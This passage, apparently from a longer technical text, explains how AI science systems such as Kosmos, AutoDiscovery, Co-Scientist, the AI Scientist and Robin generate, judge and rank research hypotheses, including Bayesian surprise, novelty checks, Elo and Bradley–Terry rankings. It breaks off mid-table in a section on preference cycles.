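Kosmos takes a dataset and a broad objective in prose, and runs for up to 12 hours. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe one dataset from a study of brain injury in mice. Researchers had activated brain cells that lower body temperature, and mice that cooled down had smaller injuries than untreated mice. Mice that had the same cells activated but were kept warm showed no such benefit in behavioural tests. The dataset contained the levels of many small molecules in the brains of all three groups, and the objective was to identify the metabolic changes that might explain why cooling protects the brain.

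In each cycle of a run, Kosmos assigns up to ten tasks to copies of a data-analysis agent and a literature-search agent. It adds a summary of each result to what Mitchener and colleagues call a "structured world model", a shared record of the agents' findings. Kosmos then queries this record to propose tasks for the next cycle. An average run includes 166 data-analysis assignments and 36 literature searches, which produce about 42,000 lines of code and cover 1,500 papers.

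In the mouse study, Kosmos first compared the groups and found that the largest changes involved nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. In later tasks, it investigated where the extra nucleotides came from. Cells can recycle nucleotides from used parts or make them from scratch, so Kosmos looked for the correlations expected if the cells were making new ones. It found no strong correlations and concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides. The researchers who collected the data had reached much the same explanation in work they hadn't yet published.

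The user asked about metabolic changes, and Kosmos narrowed this to a comparison of recycling with new production without being told to. But the user had already limited the possible answers considerably by supplying measurements of small molecules. If the protection had come mainly from a change in blood flow, this dataset could have shown at most some of that change's side effects.

The data also limited how certain the answer could be. They showed the molecules at only one moment, but distinguishing recycling from new production requires measuring how molecules move through the cell over time. Mitchener and colleagues therefore say the conclusion about new production isn't definitive. A better-worded objective wouldn't have changed this, although a person planning the analysis might have noticed the problem before starting.

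Kosmos also decides when it has met the objective, and then writes three or four reports in which each statement cites a paper or a piece of analysis. Expert scientists checked 102 statements from three reports. They found that 85.5 percent of the data-analysis statements were accurate, as were 82.1 percent of the literature statements, but only 57.9 percent of the statements that combined the two into an interpretation. Kosmos is therefore least reliable at interpretation, which an open objective depends on heavily and largely leaves to the system.

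### A dataset with no question

AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, takes a dataset, a description of the data, and a budget of hypotheses to test, and needs no research question. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) set the budget at 500 hypotheses in *AutoDiscovery*. For each hypothesis, agents plan an analysis, write and run the code, and review the result.

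With no question to answer, AutoDiscovery needs another way to decide which hypotheses to pursue. It uses Bayesian surprise, which measures how far new evidence changes a belief. The belief in this case belongs to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The software asks the model *n* times whether a hypothesis is true, first without the results of the analysis and then with them, and counts the "true" answers. It turns these counts into two beta distributions, which describe how likely the model thinks it is that the data support the hypothesis, and how sure it is of that:

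$$P_{\text{before}} = \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k_{\text{before}},\; 1 + n - k_{\text{before}})$$

$$P_{\text{after}} = \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k_{\text{before}} + k_{\text{after}},\; 1 + 2n - k_{\text{before}} - k_{\text{after}})$$

Here *k* is the number of "true" answers. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

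$$\text{surprise} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{after}} \parallel P_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the hypothesis is that schools with smaller classes have higher test scores, and the software asks the model whether this is true ten times before showing it the analysis and ten times after. The model answers "true" eight times before and once after. The distribution before the analysis is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75, and the distribution after it is Beta(10, 12), with a mean of about 0.45. The surprise is about 2.43 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

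AutoDiscovery counts a hypothesis as surprising only if the mean belief crosses a threshold, normally one half. In this example, the hypothesis would count only if the model answered "true" at most twice after seeing the results. Four "true" answers would lower the mean only to 0.59, because the second distribution also includes the earlier answers.

The software arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the results above it. It favors branches where a large share of the hypotheses have been surprising, but gives a bonus to rarely visited ones so it doesn't use its whole budget on one early success. On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, this method found 5 to 29 percent more surprising hypotheses than other search methods with the same budget.

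GPT-4o's beliefs are an odd standard for science, since a result that surprises the model could be familiar to any specialist. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues had people with master's degrees or doctorates in science and technical subjects assess 1,620 hypotheses from four versions of the search. Three people judged each hypothesis. When Bayesian surprise guided the search, 67 percent of the hypotheses also surprised the human judges. The figure was 11 percent when the software simply asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, 15 percent when it asked whether the hypothesis was interesting, and 21 percent when it asked whether the hypothesis was useful.

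This is good evidence that measuring a change in belief works better than asking a model for its opinion, but it doesn't show that the method finds better research questions. The human judges rated the hypotheses about equally interesting and useful whichever version of the search produced them, so a researcher who wants useful results has no clear reason, on this evidence, to prefer hypotheses that changed the model's belief.

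Surprising results can also be false. If a dataset contained no real relationships, 500 tests at the usual 5 percent significance level would still produce about 25 apparent ones, and a search for surprise would tend to pick these out. But in most of the surprises, the model had rated a hypothesis as likely and the data then didn't support it. Some of these may be real discoveries, but a small or noisy dataset can also fail to show a relationship that exists. Reviewers judged about 98 percent of a sample of 175 experiments on one dataset to be valid and correctly coded, so simple coding errors are an unlikely explanation, though correct code can still produce a chance result.

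### The price of an exact score

An evaluator gives the user the firmest control over the target, but only if a computer can calculate success. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that passing a reliable evaluator is strong evidence for a candidate, but that science that relies on evaluators is limited to domains that have them. Novikov and colleagues likewise exclude tasks that require manual experiments.

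A good simulator can somewhat extend the range of problems that code can score. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how it assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres, with an evaluator that replayed records of past workloads. Engineers tested the best rule it found on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then deployed it across the company. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. The engineers could check the simulated score against the real result, and the two agreed.

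Biologists rarely have a simulator that good. A laboratory could score candidate drugs with a program that predicts how strongly they bind to a protein, and a search would then find molecules with excellent scores. Some might score well because of errors in the program, much as AlphaEvolve exploited the straight lines in the graph problem. Others might bind well but still do nothing for the patient. An exact score for the wrong quantity can be worse than a vague goal because the search optimizes it so thoroughly.

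A biologist who can't calculate a score for success can still choose the question by giving Kosmos a narrow objective, but the software then determines what counts as an answer. With AutoDiscovery, the biologist doesn't choose the question either. Their choice of dataset still affects the hypotheses, but the reward depends only on how surprising a result is to the language model, so they have no direct way to make the search favour questions that matter to patients.

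## The criteria a hypothesis is judged by

Few biological hypotheses come with a program that can score them, so a language model judges them against a set of criteria. Gottweis and colleagues list five default criteria for Co-Scientist: fit to the research goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. Other systems and users add feasibility, which appeared in the ALS example, and interestingness, which the first AI Scientist rates.

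| Criterion | The question | A hypothesis that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the goal | Does it answer the request within the stated limits? | A transplant method, when the request was for an approved drug |
| Plausibility | Is it free of obvious flaws, given what people know? | A drug that can't enter the cells it has to kill |
| Novelty | Has anyone already proposed it? | A treatment that a journal described last year |
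| Testability | Could an experiment show it to be wrong? | "Many factors contribute to the disease" |
| Feasibility | Can this laboratory run that experiment? | A ten-year patient study, for a group with one year of funding |
| Interestingness | Would specialists want to know the answer? | A tiny change to a setting that hardly anyone uses |
| Safety | Could the research itself cause harm? | A way to make a virus spread more easily |

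### Criteria that are easy to confuse

To be plausible under Co-Scientist's definition, a hypothesis must have no readily apparent flaws and must state and justify any contradiction with earlier work. A hypothesis can therefore be plausible even if it contradicts a textbook or is false. For example, Penadés and Costa's group once held the plausible but false belief that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage in the same cell.

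The Reflection agent's most thorough check splits a hypothesis into assumptions, splits those into smaller ones, and judges each one separately from the rest. This can expose a faulty step in a persuasive argument. But the agent bases its judgments on the literature and the model's knowledge, so this check can't replace an experiment.

A hypothesis's novelty depends on what people have already proposed, which also makes it different from how surprising a result is, since that depends on what someone expected. If nobody has tried a certain cholesterol drug on a certain leukaemia cell line, the prediction that it will do nothing is novel, but few people would be surprised if it came true. A repeat of a famous experiment can give a surprising result even though the hypothesis is decades old.

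The definition of novelty depends on the kind of hypothesis. Gottweis and colleagues define a novel target as a gene, protein or pathway that wasn't already known as a target for treating the disease, so a familiar cancer target can be novel in liver fibrosis. A novel mechanism is one that the literature doesn't explicitly describe. By that definition, the cf-PICI answer was novel even though, as Penadés said, all its pieces had already been published.

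Testability and feasibility overlap in Co-Scientist because its definition of testability includes the constraints the scientist sets. A researcher who states no constraints may get hypotheses that somebody could test, but not with the equipment in the researcher's own laboratory.

The default safety criterion concerns dangerous or unethical research, not a drug's side effects. A fairly toxic drug can pass because testing it on cells in a dish endangers nobody. Its toxicity counts only as a weakness of the proposed treatment.

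None of the five default criteria covers the importance of the answer. Gottweis and colleagues had experts rate hypotheses separately for novelty and impact, defining impact as addressing a significant open question and having the potential to advance understanding or lead to practical uses. A researcher who wants Co-Scientist to consider importance would be wise to include it in the goal.

### Who sets the criteria

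Google's five criteria apply unless the scientist changes them. The plan configuration can include extra criteria, and it records whether hypotheses have to be novel. A group that wants to recheck a disputed finding could drop that requirement. Safety differs from the other criteria because an unsafe hypothesis is kept out of the tournament however novel it is.

Gottweis and colleagues put seven preferences in the goal when they searched for new cancer treatments among drugs already approved for other uses. For example, they asked Co-Scientist to explain how each drug works, list the diseases it already treats, and discuss earlier research and its difficulties. They also rewrote prompts for the Generation and Ranking agents to keep the search within a list of 2,300 approved drugs. Outside users can write preferences like these, but probably only Google can rewrite the agents' prompts, because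 the full source code isn't public.

In the AI Scientist, the model that proposes an idea also rates it. In the version that starts from a code template, the model scores each idea from 1 to 10 on interestingness, feasibility and novelty, with a prompt instruction to be "cautious and realistic". The user must supply scores on the same three criteria for the seed ideas.

These scores seem to change nothing. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system independently and gave one of their seed ideas an 8 for interestingness and a 7 for each of the other two qualities. They saw no effect from the seed scores, and found that the software made no further use of the scores it gave its own ideas. A separate label, which marks each idea as novel or not, does affect what happens next.

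### Novelty depends on the search

Novelty is the hardest of these criteria to check. A model can often find a flaw in an argument by reading it, but to detect that a hypothesis has already been published, the model has to recall the earlier paper or find it.

To measure how much it matters to find earlier work, Gottweis and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what difference it makes. They took 200 ideas from recent papers on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review. All the papers were newer than the model's training data. Since the ideas were already public, a good reviewer should have given them low scores for novelty.

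Without a search tool, the Reflection agent gave the ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10, which meant "very likely novel" on its scale. With web search, the average fell to 2.38, or "trivially modified". The first score was an understandable mistake, because the ideas were new compared with the training data. Co-Scientist's quick initial review doesn't use search, so only the later, full review can correct this kind of error.

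The test covers the easiest case, in which the search can find the paper the idea came from. An earlier proposal that uses another field's vocabulary, or is spread over three articles, would be harder to recognise. The test also included no new ideas. An agent that called every idea old would have done even better on it, so the result doesn't show how often Co-Scientist rejects an original idea by mistake.

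A poor literature search doesn't help much, as Beel and colleagues' evaluation of the AI Scientist shows. They asked it for ways to make recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, use less energy. It produced ten ideas. For each one, it searched Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, by keyword and read the titles and abstracts of up to ten results. It could repeat this up to ten times before judging the idea.

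The AI Scientist labelled all ten ideas and both seed ideas as novel. The ten included micro-batching, a well-known technique that divides the examples used in each training step into smaller groups, and a well-known hybrid form of a standard recommendation method. One seed idea, e-fold cross-validation, was quite recent, but Semantic Scholar already had papers on it under that exact name. The AI Scientist missed this overlap even though it was about as easy to detect as the cases in Co-Scientist's ablation.

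The check passed both seed ideas and at least two of the ten others even though they were clearly known, which is a high error rate for a filter meant to catch known ideas. It had rejected a few ideas in earlier trials, so it didn't always give the same answer. The evaluation was small, with one research area, one dataset and twelve ideas, and some of the techniques may have been new to recommender systems even if they were old elsewhere.

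The decision rule is probably part of the reason. The prompt instructs the model to call an idea novel if, after enough searching, it hasn't found a paper that overlaps significantly, so a badly chosen keyword makes an idea look more original. Co-Scientist without search also mistook known ideas for novel ones, and this error is likely in any novelty check that treats a failure to find prior work as evidence that none exists.

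The 2026 version changed the check in one of its two modes. According to Clune, the mode with a code template still has the three scores and up to ten rounds of searching. In the mode without a template, the model searches while writing the idea. It has to search at least once before it settles on a proposal, and it can revise the proposal in response to what it finds. The idea format in this mode replaces the scores with written sections on related work and risks.

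This change is sensible because a model that finds a similar paper early can alter its idea. But the search still uses Semantic Scholar, and a language model still decides which papers overlap, so the new mode could make the same kind of mistake.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, provide some indirect evidence on the new mode. They had several systems propose ideas on 40 scientific topics, using two underlying models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2. Three other models compared each idea with up to ten related papers and estimated how much of its method researchers had already applied to the same task. The template version's idea stage ran without any literature, and its ideas averaged 5.81 out of 10 for novelty with GPT-5.4 and 6.16 with GLM-5.2. The template-free version, which ran its own searches, averaged 6.23 and 6.44. These gains are small enough to be due to chance,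 and the two versions differ in more than their use of search.

The model judges are only a rough guide. Yu and colleagues tested them on an older set of ideas that experts had rated, and the correlation between the judges' novelty scores and the experts' was 0.39, where 1 would mean that both ranked the ideas in the same order. The team had also used that set while developing the judge, so agreement on new ideas could be lower.

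### A proposal that was partly new

A novelty review can be more useful than the score it ends with. For part of the leukaemia work, Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for drugs that nobody had repurposed for the disease and that had no earlier laboratory evidence of working against it. One of its proposals was KIRA6, which blocks a protein called IRE1α. Cells rely on this protein when too many of their other proteins misfold. Leukaemia cells make proteins quickly, so the hypothesis was that they would die if IRE1α were blocked, especially those with a mutation in the gene *FLT3*.

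Co-Scientist's review separated what researchers had already explored from what seemed new:

| Already explored | Apparently new |
|---|---|
| Attacking leukaemia through the cell's response to misfolded proteins | Using KIRA6 against this leukaemia |
| Targeting the IRE1α pathway to make the leukaemia drug venetoclax work better | Combining KIRA6 with drugs that block FLT3, or with chemotherapy |
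| Treating the leukaemia with drugs that block FLT3 | Aiming KIRA6 at leukaemia cells with the *FLT3* mutation |

The review gave the idea a 3, apparently out of 5, for "a moderate level of novelty". That score could lead two researchers to opposite decisions, and the table lets both of them see why. A researcher looking for a new target should turn the proposal down, because other groups had already worked on IRE1α in this leukaemia, but one looking for a new use for a compound could reasonably go ahead.

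Gottweis and colleagues take the review as a sign that Co-Scientist is "reasonably well-calibrated" about novelty. The review is sensible, but one example can't establish calibration, which means that scores are right on average over many cases. The agent also judged KIRA6 to be new based on the abstracts of a short list of articles. It recommended a thorough search beyond them, including for any work on KIRA6 in other blood cancers.

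Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss earlier work behind a paywall. It also has little access to negative results, which scientists often leave unpublished. If laboratories had tried an idea and failed without publishing the result, the idea would probably look new.

The same output shows that plausibility guarantees little. A second review listed seven assumptions behind the proposal, judged six plausible, and marked the seventh, that KIRA6 would be acceptably safe, as unknown. The proposal concentrated on MOLM-13, a leukaemia cell line with the *FLT3* mutation, but this line turned out to be the least sensitive of the four leukaemia lines tested in the laboratory.

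### When criteria conflict

The literature that makes a hypothesis plausible also tends to make it less novel. In the KIRA6 reviews, the same two articles on misfolded proteins in leukaemia counted as support for the mechanism and as a reason to call the idea less original. The ablation shows this on a larger scale, since the Reflection agent's average correctness score rose from 7.4 to 8.46 when it could search, while its novelty score fell.

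Patient safety can also conflict with novelty. Gottweis and colleagues define a repurposing candidate as an existing drug with an established safety profile, but KIRA6 had never been through clinical trials. Doctors know most about the side effects of drugs they have used for decades, and researchers are more likely to have already tried those drugs against leukaemia. Asking for candidates with no earlier evidence therefore favours compounds whose side effects are less well known.

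Feasibility often conflicts with originality as well, because a familiar method is easier to carry out. Yu and colleagues had their model judges rate both qualities out of 10. In this part of the study, the judges rated originality from memory, without looking up related papers. The averages for ideas from GPT-5.4 were:

| Source of the ideas | Originality | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Research Ideation Agent, an earlier idea generator | 7.16 | 4.37 |
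| Creative AI Researcher, Yu and colleagues' own system | 6.75 | 4.97 |
| A single prompt to the model | 6.38 | 4.38 |
| AI Scientist without a template | 6.13 | 6.02 |
| AI Scientist, template version | 4.69 | 7.90 |

The most original ideas were the least feasible, and vice versa. Some comparisons didn't follow this pattern. The single prompt did worse than the Creative AI Researcher on both measures, and with GLM-5.2, the Creative AI Researcher beat the Research Ideation Agent on both. A better method can improve the whole set of ideas, but a judge picking from that set will still face choices between bold ideas and practical ones.

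The outcome of such a choice depends on how much each quality counts. Suppose a judge combines the two scores, giving originality a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and feasibility the rest:

$$\text{total} = w \times \text{originality} + (1 - w) \times \text{feasibility}$$

With the averages in the table and a weight of *w* on originality, the Research Ideation Agent's ideas total 4.37 + 2.79*w*, and those from the AI Scientist's template version total 7.90 − 3.21*w*. The Research Ideation Agent's ideas rank higher when *w* is above about 0.59. Two judges who agree on every score would therefore prefer different sets of ideas if one gave originality 65 percent of the weight and the other gave it 50 percent.

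Co-Scientist's published comparison prompts list criteria without weights. In the ALS example, the prompt lists the attributes "Novelty, Feasibility" but doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. The model that compares two hypotheses has to make that trade-off itself, and may make it differently in the next comparison. Co-Scientist records the reasoning behind its decisions, which might show that a hypothesis won because it was original, but not how much less original it could have been and still have won.

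### A value judgement inside the ranking

How much risk to accept for a chance at something new is a value judgement that depends on who is asking. A doctoral student with a year left needs an experiment that will produce a result. A well-funded laboratory can accept nine failures for one important success. A patient group may care little about originality if an old drug works. Which of them is right can't be settled from the literature, and the judge model's ranking can reflect their circumstances only if someone describes them.

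When the prompt doesn't specify how to weight the criteria, the weighting depends on the model rather than the scientist, usually without anyone noticing. Human referees disagree about how much novelty matters, so an unusual idea that one rejects may appeal to another. But if thousands of scientists use the same judge model, its weighting could push them all in a similar direction. Gottweis and colleagues mention the risk of "homogenizing research directions" among the limitations of such systems.

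Scientists can write their own criteria and priorities. A student, for example, could ask for hypotheses that one person can test within three months, with novelty used only to rank those that qualify. This removes much of the model's discretion because it orders the criteria and sets a clear threshold for feasibility. "Prioritise feasibility" leaves more discretion because it doesn't specify how large a gain in novelty would justify a harder experiment.

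People rarely use explicit weights. A grant panel trades originality against risk without a formula, and many scientists would struggle to say how much weight they give each. They may find out only when they choose between two real proposals, much as the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve worked out what they wanted by looking at results. Requiring exact weights at the start could produce numbers that nobody believes in.

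These replies show that a scientist can keep control of the trade-off with some effort. One who accepts the defaults leaves the decision to Google and its model, which may be reasonable if they have no strong view. Separate scores give the scientist some of that control back. Co-Scientist gave KIRA6 a 4 in the review that covered correctness and whether to test the idea, and a 3 for novelty, so a scientist can weigh the two as they like. But they can do this only for the hypotheses they read, and the model's own weighting has already helped decide which ones reach the shortlist.

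## Ranking hypotheses by pairwise comparison

A run can produce far more hypotheses than a scientist will read, so the software has to rank them. Co-Scientist and Robin both have a language model compare hypotheses two at a time and compute a ranking from the results. They differ in how they choose the pairs and how they turn wins into ranks.

### Why the software compares pairs

A simpler method would be to have a model score each hypothesis out of 10 and sort them by score. This takes one judgement per hypothesis, while comparing every pair among *n* hypotheses takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgements, or 4,950 for 100 hypotheses.

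Scores from separate reviews aren't on the same scale. For example, Co-Scientist's Reflection agent rated the same published ideas as far more novel when it couldn't search the web. If it had used search to review only some of the hypotheses, sorting them all by score would mostly have separated those from the rest.

When the Ranking agent compares two hypotheses, it reads the Reflection agent's reviews, which still contain scores. But the template for a simple comparison, in Gottweis and colleagues' supplement, includes an instruction to disregard the scores because they "may not be directly comparable across reviews". The model reads both hypotheses in one prompt with one set of criteria, and it has to choose between them even if it would have given both an 8. *EvoSci* (Xiong, Ren and Xiong, 2026) cites earlier studies in which language models agreed better with human experts when they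 compared pairs than when they gave absolute scores.

A comparison gives less information than a trustworthy score would. It shows which hypothesis won but not by how much, and one of the two wins even if both are bad.

### How Elo ratings work

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that Co-Scientist uses. If hypotheses A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected result for A is:

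$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Since these matches have no draws, this is the probability that A wins. It is 0.5 when the ratings are equal and about 0.91 when A is 400 points ahead. After the match, A's new rating is:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and $K$ is the largest possible change from one match. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

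Every new hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts with a rating of 1200. The published pseudocode has a step for calculating new ratings but gives no value for *K*, so the examples here use 32, a common value in chess, for illustration.

Suppose two new hypotheses, each rated 1200, are compared. Each has an expected result of 0.5, so the winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and rises to 1216, while the loser drops to 1184. The winner is then compared with a hypothesis rated 1350, which gives it an expected result of 0.32. If it wins, it gains about 22 points and reaches 1238, and the higher-rated hypothesis falls to 1328. If it loses, it drops about 10 points, to 1206. An upset changes the ratings more than an expected result does because it is stronger evidence that the ratings were wrong.

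A good hypothesis generated late in a run still needs several wins to reach a high rating. With *K* at 32, a new hypothesis would have to beat eight different rivals rated 1350 in a row to pass 1350. According to the pseudocode, Co-Scientist's main loop stops once it reaches a maximum number of ideas or a maximum number of matches per idea, so a late hypothesis may have had few matches. A larger *K* would raise its rating faster with each win, but a wrong judgement would also change the ratings more.

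The ratings are also purely relative. The winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, and every new hypothesis starts at 1200, so the average stays at 1200 regardless of the hypotheses' quality. A hypothesis rated 1400 did well against the others in its own run, but it isn't necessarily better than one rated 1300 in a run on another goal.

### A match in Co-Scientist

The Ranking agent compares only some pairs. It prioritizes new hypotheses, which need matches to establish their ratings, and highly rated ones, whose exact order matters most to the scientist. It is also more likely to pair hypotheses with similar content, using the Proximity agent's graph of how similar each pair is in light of the research goal. A comment in the pseudocode adds a preference for pairs with similar Elo ratings.

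Pairing similar hypotheses lets the model focus on their differences, such as the choice of drug when two proposals target the same protein. But these matches are often close. When Gottweis and colleagues tested the Proximity agent, which scored similarity from 1 to 5, pairs that scored 4 or 5 consistently differed little in quality.

Too many matches between similar hypotheses could also distort the ranking. Suppose ten excellent proposals about one protein are compared only with each other, as are ten poor proposals about another protein. Both groups will average 1200, and the best of the poor proposals could end up with the same rating as the best of the excellent ones. Only matches between the groups can correct this. Co-Scientist prioritizes highly rated hypotheses, so it probably compares the top hypotheses from different groups, but the ratings of those in the middle may be corrected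 less.

After choosing a pair, the Ranking agent fills in a prompt with the research goal, the criteria, any extra notes, the two hypotheses and a review of each. To save compute, it compares lower-ranked hypotheses in a single turn, in which the model writes a short rationale and names the winner.

For top-ranked hypotheses, the model simulates a debate. The template describes a panel of experts with no prior preference for either hypothesis, and the model writes all their parts. The debate opens with a summary of both hypotheses and their reviews. The simulated experts then ask questions, look for weaknesses and discuss matters such as correctness, usefulness and originality. The debate typically takes three to five turns, with a limit of ten, and ends with a verdict. Unlike the template for simple comparisons, the debate template has no instruction to disregard the review scores, so the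 scores may have more influence at the top of the ranking.

The supplement includes an abridged match between two explanations for ALS. In Idea 1, the protein TDP-43 gets stuck at the pores of the cell nucleus. In Idea 2, the integrated stress response, which normally helps cells cope with damage, triggers the disease. One simulated expert asks whether Idea 1 differs from the well-known finding that TDP-43 ends up in the wrong part of the cell. Two others ask for evidence that the stress response is a cause of the disease and not a reaction to it. The third expert describes Idea 2 as high-risk and high-reward, but prefers the "more grounded" Idea 1 "given that we can only choose one". The second expert agrees, and Idea 1 wins.

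The remark about choosing only one echoes the template's premise that only one of the two hypotheses can go ahead. That premise suits a scientist who can run only one experiment. A laboratory that can test ten drugs might want eight safe candidates and two risky ones, but if the premise makes the model cautious in every debate, the risky ones will lose repeatedly and may never reach the shortlist. A researcher who wants some risky candidates would do well to ask for them in the goal.

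### Order bias and the value of debate

A language model's choice can depend on which hypothesis comes first in the prompt. Gottweis and colleagues measured this order bias by running 2,000 matches in both orders with two versions of Google's Gemini model, Flash 2.0 and Flash 2.5. With the simple prompt, Flash 2.0 tended to favour the second hypothesis. The debate prompt almost eliminated this bias.

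Even a moderate position bias can affect the ranking. If the second position wins 60 percent of matches between equally good hypotheses, a hypothesis that always came second would end up about 70 Elo points above an equal that always came first. Assigning positions at random should average out the advantage over many matches, but a hypothesis with only a few matches could still gain or lose from its positions.

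Gottweis and colleagues also tested whether debate leads to better choices, using pairs in which only one idea was correct. In 2,000 matches between ideas with any rating, debate was about as accurate as the simple prompt with Flash 2.0 and more accurate with Flash 2.5. In another 1,800 matches between highly rated ideas, debate was significantly more accurate with either model. But these matches had a right answer, and debate may help less when two untested hypotheses are both plausible.

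The results support saving debates for the top of the ranking, as Co-Scientist does. But they also mean that the comparisons most open to order bias are lower down, where new hypotheses, which enter with a rating of 1200, presumably start. One remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and combine the answers. The accuracy test did this, with two judgements in each order, but the pseudocode for the tournament shows only one debate per match.

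### New versions of the leaders

The tournament also determines which hypotheses the software develops further. In the pseudocode, when the hypotheses stop improving, the Supervisor agent assigns the top five to the Evolution agent. The Evolution agent can combine the best parts of two hypotheses, simplify one to make it easier to test, or search the literature to fill gaps in the reasoning. It can also use the top hypotheses as inspiration for a quite different one.

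The Evolution agent's new version of a hypothesis never replaces the original, so a bad rewrite can't displace a good hypothesis. The new version goes to the Reflection agent for review and then enters the tournament with a rating of 1200, like any other new hypothesis. Even if it combines two hypotheses rated 1400 and 1380, it starts at 1200 and has to win its own matches. Some of these may be against the two originals, since the Ranking agent favours pairs with similar content.

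Early luck can have lasting effects. A mediocre hypothesis that wins a few close matches early in the run may get several descendants, while a better one that narrowly loses gets none. Co-Scientist partly offsets this by continuing to generate hypotheses from scratch, and its Evolution agent has a prompt for "out-of-the-box" ideas that move away from the existing ones.

Gottweis and colleagues tested the Evolution agent on 150 questions from GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. A rewritten answer ranked first on 134 of them. On those 134, the best rewritten answer was correct 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 70.9 percent for the best original answer. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 11 percentage points, so the improvement may be due to chance.

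The tournament therefore favoured rewritten answers much more clearly than their accuracy justifies. There may have been more of them, giving them more chances to finish first. Rewriting may also add detail and answer likely objections, which would help in a debate whether or not the answer is right.

In a second test, on ideas from recent biology papers, rewriting raised the average score of the best hypothesis from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10. The interval for this increase runs from 0.05 to 1.7 points, so there was probably some improvement, although the scores came from an automated evaluation.

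### Robin's tournament

Robin uses pairwise comparison twice, first to choose a disease mechanism and its laboratory test, then to rank drugs. OpenAI's o4-mini writes the hypotheses and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges them (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). In Co-Scientist, the same family of models does both.

With up to 25 hypotheses, Robin's judge compares every possible pair, which takes at most 300 comparisons. With more than 25, the software picks 300 pairs at random, so if there are 100 hypotheses, each appears in about six comparisons.

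| Hypotheses | Possible pairs | Comparisons | Average per hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 9 |
| 25 | 300 | 300 | 24 |
| 30 | 435 | 300 | 20 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 300 | 6 |

For macular degeneration, Robin chose among 10 mechanisms and then ranked 30 drugs, so both tournaments had a reasonable number of comparisons.

Robin then estimates each hypothesis's strength with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If hypotheses *i* and *j* have strengths $p_i$ and $p_j$, which are positive numbers, the probability that *i* wins is:

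$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A hypothesis with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 75 percent of comparisons. The usual way to estimate the strengths is to find the values that make the observed results most likely. With those values, each hypothesis's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

$$w_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

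Here $w_i$ is the number of comparisons that *i* won, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times it met *j*.

Elo uses the same formula as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, with strengths written as $p_i = 10^{R_i/400}$, so a strength ratio of 3 to 1 corresponds to a gap of about 191 Elo points. Elo adjusts two ratings after each match, which suits Co-Scientist because new hypotheses keep arriving, but it also means that the order of the matches affects the result. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model uses all the results at once, so their order makes no difference. It suits Robin, which has a complete list of hypotheses before it starts comparing.

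When every pair of hypotheses has been compared once, the standard estimate ranks them in the same order as a count of wins. The model becomes useful above 25 hypotheses, where some are compared with stronger competitors than others are. A drug that wins 12 of 20 comparisons against strong candidates can then rank above one that wins 13 of 20 against weak ones.

No model can make up for a lack of comparisons. Suppose 100 hypotheses were equally good, so every comparison was a coin toss. Some would have fewer than six comparisons, and four or five would probably win all of theirs and lead the ranking by luck alone. A researcher who asks Robin for 100 drugs instead of 30 gets a wider search but a much less reliable ranking, unless they also raise the limit on comparisons.

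### How experts shaped Robin's judge

Ghareeb and colleagues based the judge's prompt for ranking drugs on human judgements. Experts compared pairs of drug candidates that Robin had proposed. The team gave the results to another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote a prompt meant to produce similar decisions. Among other things, that prompt prioritizes strong evidence and safety over novelty.

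The experts' priorities therefore influence every later ranking that uses the prompt, including rankings for diseases they never considered. Robin's code is open, so users can change the prompt. The experts compared drugs, not laboratory tests, so their comparisons gave no direct guidance on the choice of assay.

Ghareeb and colleagues also checked how often a judge would make the same choice when it saw the same pair again. The language model repeated its choice in 88 percent of cases, and the human experts did so in 61 percent. Since random choices would match half the time, the experts' figure is low. As a rough guide, suppose a judge has a favourite in every pair and picks it with the same probability *q* each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is then:

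$$q^2 + (1 - q)^2$$

A repeat rate of 61 percent means that the experts picked their favourite about 73 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for the language model. The experts may have found many pairs nearly equal or changed their minds on a second reading. Either way, an expert's choice in a single comparison is weak evidence of what that expert would choose next time.

A judge can be consistent without being correct. One that always picked the longer hypothesis would be 100 percent consistent without using any knowledge of drugs. So would one that always picked the second hypothesis, if repeated pairs were shown in the same order. High consistency does mean that rerunning the comparisons would produce much the same ranking, including the same mistakes.

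### Cycles

Both rating methods place hypotheses on a single line from weakest to strongest. Comparisons don't always fit on a line. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen through random error, but a perfectly consistent judge can also produce such a cycle if it weighs several criteria. Suppose three hypotheses have these merits, where 3 is best:

| Hypothesis | Novelty | Plausibility | Feasibility |
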